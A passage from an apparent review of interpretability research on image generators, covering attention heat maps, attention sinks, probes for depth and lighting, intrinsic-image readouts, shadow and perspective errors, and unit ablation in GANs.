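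Once both animals were in the picture, each map covered the right animal, and Chefer and colleagues say the maps can then count as a faithful explanation. Covering the right animal makes the maps plausible, but it doesn't show that they are faithful by the definition used here.

### The map for "carrot"

A word's heat map can highlight something else even when the object it names is in the picture. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, used Stable Diffusion 2 to classify existing pictures. They added noise to a picture, had the network estimate the noise under several candidate prompts, and chose the prompt with the smallest error. For a picture of a carrot and an eggplant, they also made a DAAM map for the word "carrot".

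The map for "carrot" covered the carrot when the prompt was "an orange carrot and another object", but moved to the eggplant when the prompt was "a purple carrot and another object". This is probably because the text encoder had already mixed "purple" into the vector for "carrot". The map may well accurately record the attention to that vector, but the label "carrot" is wrong because the vector no longer represents only carrots.

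Fathi and colleagues also compared the attention with the errors that determine the classifier's choice. At the noisier steps, the error in naturally coloured pictures was larger on the other object than on the one the prompt named. In pictures with unnatural colours, such as purple bananas, the error moved to the named object. The attention followed almost the same pattern in both sets of pictures, so the heat maps did not show this change in what drove the classifier's decision.

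These pictures existed before the model processed them, so the result may not hold in the same form for generation. In one example, however, Fathi and colleagues ran all the denoising steps on a scene with a table and a round clock. With the prompt "a square table and another object", square shapes appeared on the clock while the table changed little. When the researchers left out "square", the shapes didn't appear. This is only one scene, but it shows an attribute reaching the wrong object in a picture that the model rendered.

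### Blocking the most-attended tokens

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. Chefer and colleagues found one in Stable Diffusion, the start-of-text token. It consistently received so much attention that they removed it from the maps and rescaled the rest. Rescaling makes the maps for words easier to read, but it also hides how much attention went to the start-of-text token.

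Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, tested whether Stable Diffusion 3 depends on its attention sinks. For each head and denoising step, they blocked the token that received the most attention on average. The sinks were strongest at layer 12, in the middle of the network, where the top token received about 9.5% of the attention in a sequence of more than 4,000 tokens. They compared each image with one generated from the same prompt and starting noise without blocking the token.

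Across 553 prompts, blocking the top token in layer 12 changed the agreement between prompt and picture by −0.0005 (95% confidence interval −0.0017 to +0.0007). Agreement was measured as the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the prompt and the picture, and 0.002 had been set as the smallest change that would matter in practice. Blocking the top token in three layers at once changed agreement by +0.0009, and blocking the top five tokens in layer 12 changed it by +0.0011. A check with a question-answering model also showed no loss of agreement.

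The pictures themselves changed considerably. Wu and Summa measured this with LPIPS, which scores the visible difference between two pictures, with 0 meaning they are identical. In a separate test on 64 prompts, they blocked the same token in every head of layer 12. Blocking the top sink gave an LPIPS of 0.347, compared with 0.053 for a random token. In their example pictures, the layout, viewpoint and colours often changed, but the requested objects remained.

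The sixfold difference is less surprising than it sounds, because Wu and Summa matched the number of tokens they blocked but not the attention those tokens received. A random token usually received a much smaller share, and by the formula above, blocking such a token normally changes little. The comparison is still some evidence that attention weights indicate which tokens matter, since blocking the tokens with the largest shares had a larger effect on how the picture looked. It doesn't show that a sink matters more than its share would suggest.

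The finding that CLIP agreement held also has limits. Chefer and colleagues avoided relying on CLIP's score for the full prompt because a picture of a cat alone can score well for "a cat and a dog". Wu and Summa acknowledge that their scores could miss small composition errors. When they blocked 10 or 50 tokens, CLIP agreement still held, but HPS-v2, a program trained to predict human preferences, gave the pictures lower scores than after random blocking. They also intervened in at most three layers, and the other layers may have compensated.

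In one analysis, 47,999 of the 48,000 sinks were text tokens. Wu and Summa didn't determine which ones, so the sinks could be words of the prompt, padding or markers.

### How template tokens come to hold the apple

In Qwen-Image, Li and colleagues did identify the sinks. On the same 553 prompts, which average about eight tokens, 76% of the attention from image to text went to five tokens left over from the chat template. The marker that closes the user's turn received more attention than any other text token in 54% of measurements. On much longer prompts, the template's share fell to 29%. FLUX.2, which uses a different text encoder and a much longer template, sent 92% of its image-to-text attention to its 33 template tokens on the short prompts.

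The five template tokens contain very little about the prompt when they leave the text encoder. Li and colleagues averaged them over 100 prompts and used the average to replace the template tokens of 40 other prompts. The median similarity to the original pictures was 0.99. In a few cases the object changed or disappeared, and the model drew a portrait of a person instead, as it does for an empty prompt.

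Even so, the template tokens pick up the object inside the image network. Li and colleagues cut these tokens' attention to one source at a time, starting in the first of the network's 60 blocks and extending the cut to more of them. The model still drew an apple when the tokens couldn't attend to the prompt, but the apple disappeared when they couldn't attend to the image in the first two blocks. Cutting attention to the image in the first block alone had little effect. Li and colleagues infer that the image tokens receive the word's meaning in the first block, and that the template tokens read it from the image tokens in the second. Later blocks can then read the apple from the template tokens without attending to the word again.

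They also ran the model on "An apple" and "A banana" and copied the queries, keys and values of individual heads from the banana run into the apple run. When they started with the heads that attend most to the words of the prompt, the picture drifted towards the portrait instead of turning into a banana. When they started with the heads that attend least to those words, it turned into a banana after they had copied about 18% of the network's 1,440 heads. The heads that would contribute most to a heat map for "apple" therefore did little to determine whether the model drew an apple.

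In a further swap, copying only the template tokens' queries, keys and values from the banana run disrupted the apple early on but didn't produce a banana. Li and colleagues conclude that the prompt tokens, and especially the image tokens, also hold part of the object's identity. They ran these swapping and blocking tests on a version of the model compressed to two denoising steps, and used only one of those steps, so the results provide little evidence of how the tokens' roles change over a normal run.

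Li and colleagues' head-pruning test used more steps and the full set of 553 prompts. They switched off attention heads during the last 80% of the denoising steps and measured how often the picture contained what the prompt described.

| Heads switched off | How they chose them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 76.1 |
| 288 | most attention to the prompt's words | 75.5 |
| 288 | most attention to the template tokens | 69.6 |
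| 288 | at random | 51.3 |
| 360 | most attention to the prompt's words | 74.7 |

Switching off the fifth of the heads most focused on the prompt's words barely reduced accuracy. This is probably the most direct evidence against treating a word's heat map as a map of the word's effect in this model. The result applies only after the early steps, because Li and colleagues switched off no heads while the object was taking shape.

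The heads most focused on the template tokens matter more than the prompt-reading heads, but pruning heads at random did far more damage than removing the template heads. A random selection includes heads that pass information among the image tokens, and switching off even a small share of those broke the picture into incoherent patches.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Wu and Summa found that Stable Diffusion 3 still follows the prompt without its strongest sinks, while Li and colleagues found that the sinks in Qwen-Image help hold the object in place. Both findings can be right because the experiments differ. Unlike Qwen-Image, Stable Diffusion 3 has no chat template, and its sinks may serve a different function.

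The interventions also differed in strength. Wu and Summa blocked a token in one to three layers. Li and colleagues cut off the template tokens' source of information in successive blocks, and saw little effect when they did this only in the first block. If the object's identity is spread over several kinds of token, an interruption in one layer might have very little effect in either model.

Some of the findings on Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3 agree. Replacing the template tokens with an average left most pictures from Qwen-Image almost unchanged, so a token can receive most of the attention on the text without bringing in any information that the picture needs. It gathers information inside the network and contributes that later. A better comparison would block the template tokens in every layer of Qwen-Image and the sinks in every layer of Stable Diffusion 3, then count the objects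 in both sets of pictures.

Neither study supports treating the amount of attention as a measure of importance. In Stable Diffusion 3, the tokens with the most attention weren't needed for the image to match the prompt. In Qwen-Image, the word "apple" received little attention overall but still determined the object in the image, mostly through the information it passed on in the first block.

### What reusing the maps preserves

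The best evidence that the model depends on its attention maps comes from image editing. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) generated a picture, saved its cross-attention maps and reused them while generating a second picture from an edited prompt. The second picture showed the new content but kept much of the first one's layout. Reusing the maps would not have preserved the layout if they had no influence on the picture.

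The attention formula suggests why this works. The shares determine where each token's information goes, and reusing the maps keeps them fixed. The edited prompt supplies new values, which change the information itself. This fits the rusty shovel test, where the layout stayed the same while the materials changed.

The maps therefore carry some causal information about layout, at least in models with separate cross-attention. This is consistent with the results on sinks because, as Wu and Summa point out, an attention pattern can be useful for controlling a picture without being necessary for the picture to match the prompt. When they blocked a sink, the layout of their pictures often changed, as expected if attention affects where things go more than whether they appear.

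This evidence supports the full set of attention maps more than it supports the usual heat map. Prompt-to-Prompt reuses every token's attention shares, separately for each layer and step. A heat map for "cup" sums one token's shares over all layers and steps, and nobody could recover the scene's layout from that sum alone.

### Building the explanation into the model

Another approach is to design a network whose explanation includes the values as well as the shares. In *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 2.1 from B-cos layers, which other researchers had developed for classifiers.

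For a given input x, one can summarize an ordinary network as W(x)x + b(x), where the matrix W(x) and the bias b(x) both depend on the input. The bias is a problem for explanation because it adds something that no part of the input accounts for. A B-cos layer has no bias, and each of its units computes

f(x; w) = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) · ŵᵀx

where ŵ is the unit's weight vector w scaled to length one. With B greater than 1, the output is large only if the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights, so training pushes the weights to resemble the inputs they respond to. A stack of such layers reduces to a single product, W(x)x, and each prompt token has its own part of that product. Bernold and colleagues add up a token's part over all pixels and colour channels, take the absolute value and divide by the total for all tokens. The result is the token's relevance score.

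For a prompt that mentioned a shark, the model drew none, and the word "shark" received a relevance score of 0.18%. An attention map would still have highlighted some part of the picture. On average, "flamingo" scored 27.8% and "a" 3.0%. Bernold and colleagues take the higher scores of meaningful words as support for faithfulness, but this pattern mainly shows that the scores match what people expect.

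A better test was to rebuild a picture from the tokens' contributions alone. For one picture of a penguin with a green hat, the rebuilt version was too dark, but after rescaling it was very close to the original, with a mean squared error of 0.0045. This doesn't prove that the tokens determined the picture, because the network also receives the noisy image, which Bernold and colleagues treat as a fixed part of W(x). Some of the noise's contribution may therefore be attributed to the words. The relevance score can also miss an effect, because positive and negative contributions cancel before the absolute value is taken.

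This result came from a considerably simplified model. It works directly on 64-by-64-pixel images, without the decoder, and was trained on 100,000 images chosen for five subjects: bananas, cats, goats, flamingos and penguins. To keep each token's meaning separate, it also omits the text encoder layers that mix tokens, which would cause the same problem as with "carrot". A version that used the full text encoder and predicted noise instead of the finished image made better pictures, but the rebuilt picture looked like noise, and the end-of-text marker had more relevance than the prompt's words.

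Bernold and colleagues also warn that a high relevance score for a word doesn't mean the model has understood it. One picture had a purple, cloud-like shape in the corner, which they think may come from an association between "flamingo" and purple. The score shows that the word contributed to the picture, but not whether it contributed the bird itself or only a colour associated with it.

### What a map for one word cannot show

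Even a perfectly faithful map would leave much of the scene unexplained, because it gives only one number per position for each word. The map for "cup" can show that information from the word was used in a region, but not what that information was. It may have been the shape of a cup, its usual colour or the fact that cups tend to stand on tables, and all three could produce the same map. Parts of the scene that the prompt never mentions, such as the wall behind the table or the direction of the light, have no word to map.

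A relation involves at least two objects, often in a particular order. "A cup on a table" and "a table on a cup" contain the same words, and in both pictures the heat map for "on" could highlight the line where the objects meet without showing which object the model treated as the support. Tang and colleagues didn't collect enough ratings for prepositions, so there is little evidence that people can make sense of such a map.

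Heat maps are also two-dimensional, so if the cup hides part of the table, they can show where the two regions meet, but not whether the model represents the cup as nearer or the table as continuing behind it. A cup printed on a poster could have the same map as a real cup in front of the poster. Evidence about depth would have to come from other activations in the model.

Finally, a heat map that adds up attention across steps doesn't show when that attention occurred. Suppose that at one position "red" has shares of 0.6 in an early step and 0.1 in a late one, while "cup" has 0.1 and then 0.6. Both add up to 0.7. Yet early and late shares can have very different consequences, since the final steps no longer move objects, which is why Chefer and colleagues stopped adjusting the latent halfway through. Separate maps for each step would restore the order but still not show which early change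 caused which later one.

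## Reading depth, surfaces and lighting from a model's activations

Heat maps can't show depth, so researchers have looked for it in a model's activations, either by using linear probes or by slightly altering the generator to output a depth map instead of a picture. Both approaches recover much of a scene's geometry, but generated pictures can still have shadows that point in conflicting directions and parallel edges that don't converge where they should.

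### How a linear probe works

At each image position, a layer outputs a list of numbers, a₁ to a_c. A linear probe for depth multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

d̂ = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_c a_c

Suppose a layer had only three numbers per position, and the probe's learned weights were 0.5, 2 and −1. A position on the cup with activations (0.4, 0.9, 0.2) would get 0.2 + 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.8. A position on the wall with activations (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) would get 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.2. If higher values mean nearer, the probe predicts that the cup is in front of the wall.

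Researchers deliberately keep the probe simple, because a large network trained on the same activations might compute depth from edges and textures. Its success would be weak evidence that the model itself represents depth. A probe that is only a weighted sum can compute very little. It also uses the same weights at every position, so it can't learn that near things tend to be at the bottom of a picture unless the activations themselves contain the position.

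Chen and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on Stable Diffusion 1.4. One predicted how near each part of the scene was. The other classified each position as main object or background by applying a softmax to two scores. The layers they probed have between 320 and 1,280 numbers per position. The grids of positions range from 8 by 8 to 64 by 64, so they stretched each probe's output to the size of the picture before scoring it.

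They also needed labels. A generated picture has no true depth to measure, so they used two existing programs, MiDaS, which estimates depth from a single picture, and TRACER, which outlines the most prominent object. They generated 1,000 pictures and discarded those with sexual or violent content, those with no depth (such as black-and-white comic art), and those in which TRACER found no object. They also removed visibly corrupted pictures, about 10% of the total, because MiDaS and TRACER can't label them reliably. That left 617 pictures, 246 for training the probes and 371 for testing them.

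### Depth before the picture is visible

Chen and colleagues scored the object masks with the Dice coefficient, which is closely related to IoU:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

For a single picture, a Dice of 0.85 corresponds to an IoU of about 0.74. The measure for depth was the root mean squared error between the probe's map and MiDaS's. MiDaS estimates only relative depth, so this error isn't in metres and is only useful for comparisons.

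| Source of the activations | Step (of 15) | Dice for the main object | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Trained network | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Network with random weights | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Autoencoder, given the latent | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Autoencoder, given the latent | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The probes did far worse on the network with random weights, so their success depends on something the network learned in training.

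The labels describe the finished picture, so at step 5 the probe was predicting where things would be. Its accuracy was already close to its final level, although the decoded image still looked extremely noisy. In one example, an image of a hotel room, the probe had recovered the layout by step 5, while MiDaS failed on the decoded image until step 11. In another, the probe outlined the main object at step 2. Studies with sparse autoencoders also find that layout forms early.

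The comparison with MiDaS exaggerates the gap somewhat, because MiDaS was trained on natural images, not half-denoised ones. The autoencoder rows in the table are a fairer test. For those rows, Chen and colleagues probed an attention layer of the autoencoder, which processes the latent without the denoising network, and found almost nothing at step 5.

The denoising network's activations at step 5 depend only on the latent, the step number and the prompt, so the layout must already have been present in those inputs in some form. The network converts it into a form that a weighted sum can extract, which is useful if later layers use it.

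Chen and colleagues also found that depth was easier to read from self-attention layers than from convolutional ones. The convolutional layers improved only where the grid had shrunk to 8 by 8 positions, so that a filter three positions wide covered a large part of the scene. Judging whether something is near or far usually requires information about its surroundings, which self-attention can gather from anywhere in the image.

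### Moving an object by editing the activations

To test whether the model uses this information, Chen and colleagues chose a new place for the main object, 90 to 120 pixels away both horizontally and vertically. They then left the probe's weights alone and adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched the shifted mask. In simplified form, each adjustment is

a′ = a − η · ∂L(p(a), m′)/∂a

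where p is the probe, m′ is the shifted mask, L measures the mismatch between them, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The network then continued from the edited activations, with the same prompt and starting noise. They edited self-attention layers in the enlarging half of the U-Net during the first five steps. Editing more steps made almost no difference, and edits late in the process couldn't move the object effectively.

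They made five such edits for each of the 371 test pictures. The median Dice between the shifted mask and the object was 0.69 in the new picture and 0.46 in the original. An edit that had no effect would score 0.46.

If a square object is 300 pixels wide and its target is 100 pixels to the right and 100 pixels down, its Dice score with the target is (200/300)², or 0.44, when it doesn't move and (250/300)², or 0.69, when it moves exactly halfway. A median of 0.69 therefore suggests only partial control. Objects may typically have moved about half the distance, or they may have moved the full distance but changed shape.

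The result is still good evidence of a causal role. The shifts were in random directions, so an edit that merely disturbed the picture would not have moved objects systematically towards their targets. Later layers responded to the edited activations roughly as they would if those activations represented the object's position.

Chen and colleagues edited the depth representation in the same way, which reduced the median error between the requested depth map and the new picture's depth map from 1.02 without the edit to 0.63. This is limited evidence that depth itself has a causal role, because they made the requested maps by shifting the original ones sideways and up or down. A model that represented only a flat layout of regions could also respond to such an edit.

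A smaller experiment tested depth more directly. The researchers copied an object's depth map to a second place in the scene, then moved the copy farther and farther away. A second object appeared in the picture and receded as its requested depth increased, and in some cases it blurred. In one case it also shrank, but this is weaker evidence because they had shrunk the distant object in the requested map to respect perspective. They edited these maps by hand and present only examples.

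The labels also limit the result. They came from MiDaS and TRACER, so the probes learned to reproduce those models' outputs, including any consistent mistakes. Removing the distorted pictures made sense for labelling, but it excluded the cases where it would be most useful to know whether the depth representation had gone wrong too.

### Probes on real photographs

Using photographs whose properties were measured or marked by hand avoids the problem of borrowed labels. In *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023) added noise to such photographs, passed them through Stable Diffusion with an empty prompt and averaged the activations over marked regions. A linear classifier then used the difference between two regions' averages to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the first region was farther away than the second.

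They repeated the test on two models that don't generate pictures, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Each score is an AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a true pair above a false one, so random guessing would score about 50%.

| Question about two regions | Stable Diffusion | DINOv2 | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is one farther away? | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.2 |
| Are they on the same plane? | 96.3 | 94.5 | 92.3 |
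| Is this the object's shadow? | 95.4 | 95.8 | 94.9 |
| Does one support the other? | 92.1 | 92.8 | 90.6 |
| Are they on perpendicular planes? | 86.0 | 82.1 | 71.8 |
| Are they parts of one partly hidden object? | 84.8 | 84.4 | 81.2 |
| Are they the same material? | 83.6 | 83.5 | 78.7 |

Researchers can therefore read much more than depth from a model's activations, including which surface holds an object up. Zhan and colleagues point out that the lower scores for hidden objects and materials may mean either that the model represents these properties poorly or that a linear probe can't fully recover them.

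DINOv2 does about as well as Stable Diffusion on most questions, so a model can learn geometry that a probe can read without being trained to generate images. The questions are also fairly easy. For depth, Zhan and colleagues used only pairs of regions in which one was on average at least 1.2 times as far away as the other. For shadows, the probe had to match a shadow to its object. Because a shadow usually touches the object that casts it, a probe could do this well without any information about where the light was.

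### Making the generator output a depth map

A second line of research tries to extract the geometry from the generator as intrinsic images, each of which maps one physical property at every visible point. Besides depth, the usual properties are surface normals (the direction each surface faces), albedo (the surface's own colour without lighting) and shading (how the light varies across the surface).

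Bhattad, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, studied StyleGAN, an older type of generator that turns a latent code w into a picture in a single pass. They looked for a fixed offset d that would turn any picture into, for example, its own depth map:

depth map of G(w) ≈ G(w + d_depth)

Here G is the unmodified generator. They adjusted the offset d until the outputs matched the depth maps that an existing program, ZoeDepth, estimated from the pictures. They usually used about 2,000 generated scenes, though around 200 were often enough, and the search took under two minutes. The same offset worked for scenes not used in the search. Other offsets gave normals, albedo and shading, as well as outlines of beds and lamps.

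The maps were reasonably accurate. StyleGAN's depth maps differed from ZoeDepth's by 0.102 on average, compared with 0.124 to 0.139 for four other depth programs. This comparison is biased towards StyleGAN, because ZoeDepth's output had guided the search for the offset. For normals, StyleGAN did worse than the other programs, with an average difference of 0.083 against about 0.050.

Two other results depend less on agreement with the program that guided the search. In a real scene, a surface's colour is approximately its albedo multiplied by its shading. Bhattad and colleagues searched for the albedo and shading offsets separately, yet the product of the two maps was close to the original picture, and closer than the product of the guiding program's maps. They also changed the lighting in 214 scenes, which should leave the normals unchanged. The normals from ordinary estimators changed by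 about 8 degrees on average, while StyleGAN's changed much less.

If an offset could make StyleGAN produce any transformation of its pictures, producing a depth map would mean little. To check this, Bhattad and colleagues searched for an offset that swapped the left and right halves of the picture, and found none that worked. This rules out the most extreme version of the concern, but swapping halves moves everything to a new place, while a depth map keeps every outline where it was. A harder control would be a map that also keeps the outlines but has no physical meaning, such as one that gives each type of furniture an arbitrary brightness.

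### Do trained adapters reveal knowledge or add it?

Researchers have not found offsets like StyleGAN's in diffusion models. Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models*, instead added small trainable adapters to several types of generator, using a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Where a layer multiplies its input a by a weight matrix W, the adapter adds a second, much smaller product:

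o = Wa + W_u W_l a

W stays fixed, and training changes only W_u and W_l. If W has 1,280 rows and 1,280 columns, it contains about 1.6 million weights, while a rank-2 adapter has 1,280 × 2 + 2 × 1,280 = 5,120. Rank-2 adapters increased the number of weights in Stable Diffusion by 0.04% and still recovered normals fairly well. Rank-8 adapters, which were the most accurate, increased it by 0.17%.

With the adapter in place, Stable Diffusion takes a picture and outputs its normals, depth, albedo or shading in one pass, using the decoder that normally produces pictures. Du and colleagues also got usable maps from StyleGAN and from VQGAN, an autoregressive generator. They did not get usable maps from a version of StyleGAN trained on ImageNet's very varied pictures, and that version also generated poor pictures.

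The adapters are small, but they change the model, so their success could mean either that the model already represented the geometry or that the adapters learned to compute it. Du and colleagues therefore tried to use as little training as possible, and report credible maps of surface normals from as few as 250 labelled photographs. However, their comparison with other methods shows how much additional labels improved accuracy. The figures are average errors, in degrees, for the normals of real photographs.

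| Labelled photographs | Linear probe | Adapter | Retraining the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 29.1 | 27.7 | 34.4 |
| 1,000 | 28.5 | 22.2 | 25.2 |
| 4,000 | 28.5 | 20.3 | 28.0 |
| 16,000 | 28.2 | 21.3 | 27.4 |

With 250 photographs, the adapter was barely better than a linear probe. As the number of labels rose to 4,000, the adapter improved by more than 7 degrees, while the probe hardly improved. Du and colleagues think the probe does poorly because the information is spread over many layers and each probe has access to only one. That is plausible, but an adapter that only extracted information the model already had shouldn't need thousands of examples, so it probably also learned part of the computation.

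As their main control, Du and colleagues trained the same adapter on a Stable Diffusion network with random weights. It failed to recover normals, so the adapter relies on something the network learned in training. But a random network lacks everything that training provides, including the ability to detect edges and textures, so the failure doesn't show that the adapter relies on a representation of surface direction.

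They also found that better generators gave better maps. Among three face generators, the average error for surface normals fell from 20.0 to 16.9 to 15.3 degrees as realism improved, and successive versions of Stable Diffusion 1 followed the same pattern. This fits the idea that learning to generate realistic images involves learning geometry, though the face comparison covers only three generators, which differ in design as well as quality. DINOv2, which doesn't generate images, reached 19.7 degrees on real photographs with its own small adapter, slightly better than Stable Diffusion's 20.3.

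The results support a claim between the two readings. Training gives these models features from which a small adapter can learn to compute depth and surface normals with little further processing. Du and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the unmodified model computes them when it generates an image.

### Shadows and perspective in finished pictures

If generators represent geometry this well, their pictures should have consistent shadows and perspective. *Photo forensics from lighting shadows and reflections*, from the Content Authenticity Initiative, explains that a point on an object, the matching point on its shadow and the light source all lie on one line. Straight lines in a scene stay straight in a picture taken without lens distortion, so if a single lamp lights a cup and a bottle, the lines joining points on each object to the matching points on its shadow must all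 meet at the same point in the picture. Similarly, perspective requires edges that are parallel in the scene, such as opposite sides of a table, to meet at a vanishing point when extended, unless they are also parallel in the picture.

In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) ran a large-scale test of whether generated pictures violate these rules. They captioned real photographs and had the generator Kandinsky 3 make pictures from the same captions. They then trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart from their pixels, and kept only the pictures on which it was wrong or no better than chance. This removed pictures that unusual colours or textures would have given away.

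Three other classifiers received only geometric information instead of pixels. One used the outlines of objects and their shadows, another used the straight lines in the picture, and the third used a perspective field, which estimates the camera's orientation relative to the scene at every point. On indoor pictures where the pixel classifier had an AUC of 0.51, the line classifier reached 0.82. On the equivalent outdoor pictures, the perspective classifier reached 0.84. The classifiers also worked on pictures from SDXL, PixArt-α, DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly, but not on those from DeepFloyd IF.

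The shadow classifier often disagreed with the other two, so a picture can have convincing perspective but unconvincing lighting. In one such picture, two chairs cast shadows from different light sources.

These classifiers detect differences from real photographs, but a difference is not always an error. A generator that usually showed rooms from the front would produce an unusual distribution of lines without breaking any rule of perspective. Sarkar and colleagues address this with Grad-CAM, which makes a heat map of the regions that raised a classifier's score. In their examples, the highlighted regions contain real faults, such as pedestrians' shadows pointing in different directions. But the examples don't show how much of the classifiers' success comes from such faults.

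### Tests of newer models

Image generators have improved greatly since Sarkar and colleagues' study, but at least some of the next generation still made perspective errors. *ControlVP* (2025), which presents a method for correcting vanishing points, shows buildings with misaligned outlines from FLUX.1-dev as well as from the older Stable Diffusion 2.1 and PixArt-α. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the errors are.

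A model's lighting can now be measured without a classifier. In *Shedding Light*, Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues (2026) used about 23,000 photographs of indoor scenes, each lit by a flash from one of 24 directions and containing a real grey sphere. They covered the sphere with a flat grey disc and asked a model to paint in a matte sphere that matched the lighting. They then fitted a computer-rendered sphere to the result, estimated the direction of the light in the model's version and compared it with the real direction.

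They tested 16 models released over four years, from Stable Diffusion 1 to FLUX.2 and Firefly 5, and found that newer models were no more accurate. The models tended to light the sphere from the front, and their errors grew as the real light moved further to the side, up or down. One possible explanation is that frontal light is common in the training pictures, which would make it a safe guess.

Most of the models varied the lighting with the sphere's position in the room, which Giroux and colleagues take as evidence that the models do more than copy the brightness of nearby pixels. The test covers only indoor scenes with one dominant light. It also measures how a model completes an existing photograph, whereas a model that generates the whole scene can produce lighting that it handles well.

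In *Where Did the Light Come From?*, Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026) reach the more favourable conclusion that image generators have usable information about shadow direction that is missing from vision-language models, which take in pictures and answer in text. They removed an object's shadow from each of 458 photographs and asked vision-language models whether it should fall left, right or downwards. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 50.8%, compared with 33.3% for guessing and an average of 85.7% for people. A vision-language model did much better when the image editor FLUX.1 Kontext first drew the missing shadow and the model then read the direction from the edited image.

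These findings are compatible because an editor's shadows can be right often enough to help a model that performs near chance, yet still be wrong far more often than shadows in photographs. Neither 2026 lighting study repeats the test by Sarkar and colleagues, so it remains unclear how well their classifiers would do on pictures that current models generate from scratch.

### How readable depth and wrong shadows can coexist

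A shadow on a table is at the same depth as the table, so a picture's depth map could be consistent whichever way its shadows fell. Chen and colleagues didn't probe for lighting, but suggested it for later work. Zhan and colleagues probed only for which shadow belonged to which object.

Shading maps have more to do with light, and Bhattad and colleagues and Du and colleagues both recovered them. They scored the maps by comparing them with another program's estimates from the same picture. If a cup is lit from the left and the bottle beside it from the right, a correct shading map will show that inconsistency and still score highly. A high score therefore shows that the map fits the picture, but not that the picture's lighting is consistent.

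Perspective is more closely tied to depth, but getting it right requires much more precision than the depth probes do. Some of the best depth readings in Stable Diffusion came from 16-by-16 grids in which each position covers 32 by 32 pixels of the picture. If the model draws a 200-pixel table edge with its far end 3 pixels too high, the extended line will miss a vanishing point 1,000 pixels from the near end by 15 pixels. A forensic test could detect that error, but it would barely affect the depth probe's reading.

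Long-range consistency may be the hardest part. Sarkar and colleagues note that correct shadows and perspective require details to match across the whole picture, and they suspect that this needs a change in how generators work, not just more training data. Earlier work by Farid (2022), which Giroux and colleagues describe, is consistent with this. It found that the lighting on garden spheres drawn by DALL-E 2 was broadly realistic but deviated noticeably in scenes with several spheres. A model might light each object plausibly without using the same light source for the whole scene.

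The training objective may also contribute. It averages the squared error over all positions in the latent, so a narrow shadow at the wrong angle adds much less to the loss than a misplaced wall. This is only a conjecture, but it would explain why the models get large-scale depth right more easily than the exact direction of a shadow.

A model may also represent the light correctly but not use it when drawing the shadow. The intervention by Chen and colleagues shows that one model uses its representation of where the main object is, but this isn't evidence about light. To find out, researchers could train a probe for light direction on scenes with known lighting, then apply it at each object while the model generates a picture whose shadows end up conflicting. If the readings differed between the cup and the bottle, the model would not have represented a single light source for the scene.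 If they agreed, the error would be in how the later layers turned that light into shadows.

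## Switching components off and swapping them between runs

Researchers who use a probe start with a property, such as depth, and look for it in the activations. They can also start with a component of the network, interfere with it and see how the picture changes. Ablation switches the component off while the model runs, and patching replaces its activations with those from a different run. With these methods, researchers have found parts of image generators that control trees, painting styles and the apparent gender of a person. The locations of these parts differ between models and sometimes between prompts.

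### Finding the units for an object

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) was an early study of this kind. It examined generative adversarial networks (GANs), the family of generators that includes StyleGAN. A GAN is trained to produce pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real photographs. The GANs in this study took no prompt, and each had learned to draw one kind of scene, such as churches or conference rooms.

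Each layer of a GAN consists of units, and each unit outputs a small map with one number per position. Bau and colleagues turned each unit's map into a mask, much as DAAM does with attention maps, and compared it with a segmentation program's outlines. In a dining-room GAN, one unit matched tables with an IoU of 0.34 over 1,000 pictures, although the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint. In that unit's layer, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables.

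Researchers can mislabel a unit if they look at only a few pictures. One unit appeared to respond to sofas in the 20 pictures that activated it most, but across 1,000 pictures it responded mainly to ceilings.

A unit that matches trees might also have no part in drawing them. To test this, Bau and colleagues forced a set of units off and on:

x_off = f(0, r),  x_on = f(k, r)

Here f is the rest of the network, r is the units the researchers left alone, and k is the switched units' average activation where the object is present. The causal effect is the amount of the object in x_on minus the amount in x_off, averaged over many pictures. If trees covered 40% of the tested area with the units on and 5% with them off, the effect would be 0.35, before an adjustment for how common trees are. The researchers searched for the units with the largest combined effect and used the top 20.

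In generated pictures of conference rooms, switching off 20 of a layer's 512 units removed most of the people. Switching off other sets of 20 did the same for curtains and windows. For tables and chairs, switching off the best 20 units only made the objects smaller and sparser. Bau and colleagues suggest that the GAN has learned how optional each object is, since a conference room can do without curtains but not without chairs. Windows fit this idea, because they were easy to remove from conference rooms but as hard to remove from bedrooms as tables and chairs were from conference rooms.

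A simpler possible explanation is that a GAN with more than 20 units for tables, like the dining-room GAN, can still draw tables with the remaining units when 20 are switched off. Both explanations could be true, since training on rooms that always contain chairs might produce many chair units.

In a different experiment, Bau and colleagues spent about ten minutes picking out 20 units that were most active in visibly distorted pictures, then switched them off. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, fell from 43.16 to 27.14. In the study's best control, switching off 20 random units left the distance at 43.17, so the improvement depended on which units they chose.

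### A door in the sky

Bau and colleagues also switched on 20 door units at a single position in pictures of churches. A door usually appeared if the position was on a building, and its size, orientation and material matched the wall. The units were set to the same values each time, so these details must have come from the surroundings. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree.

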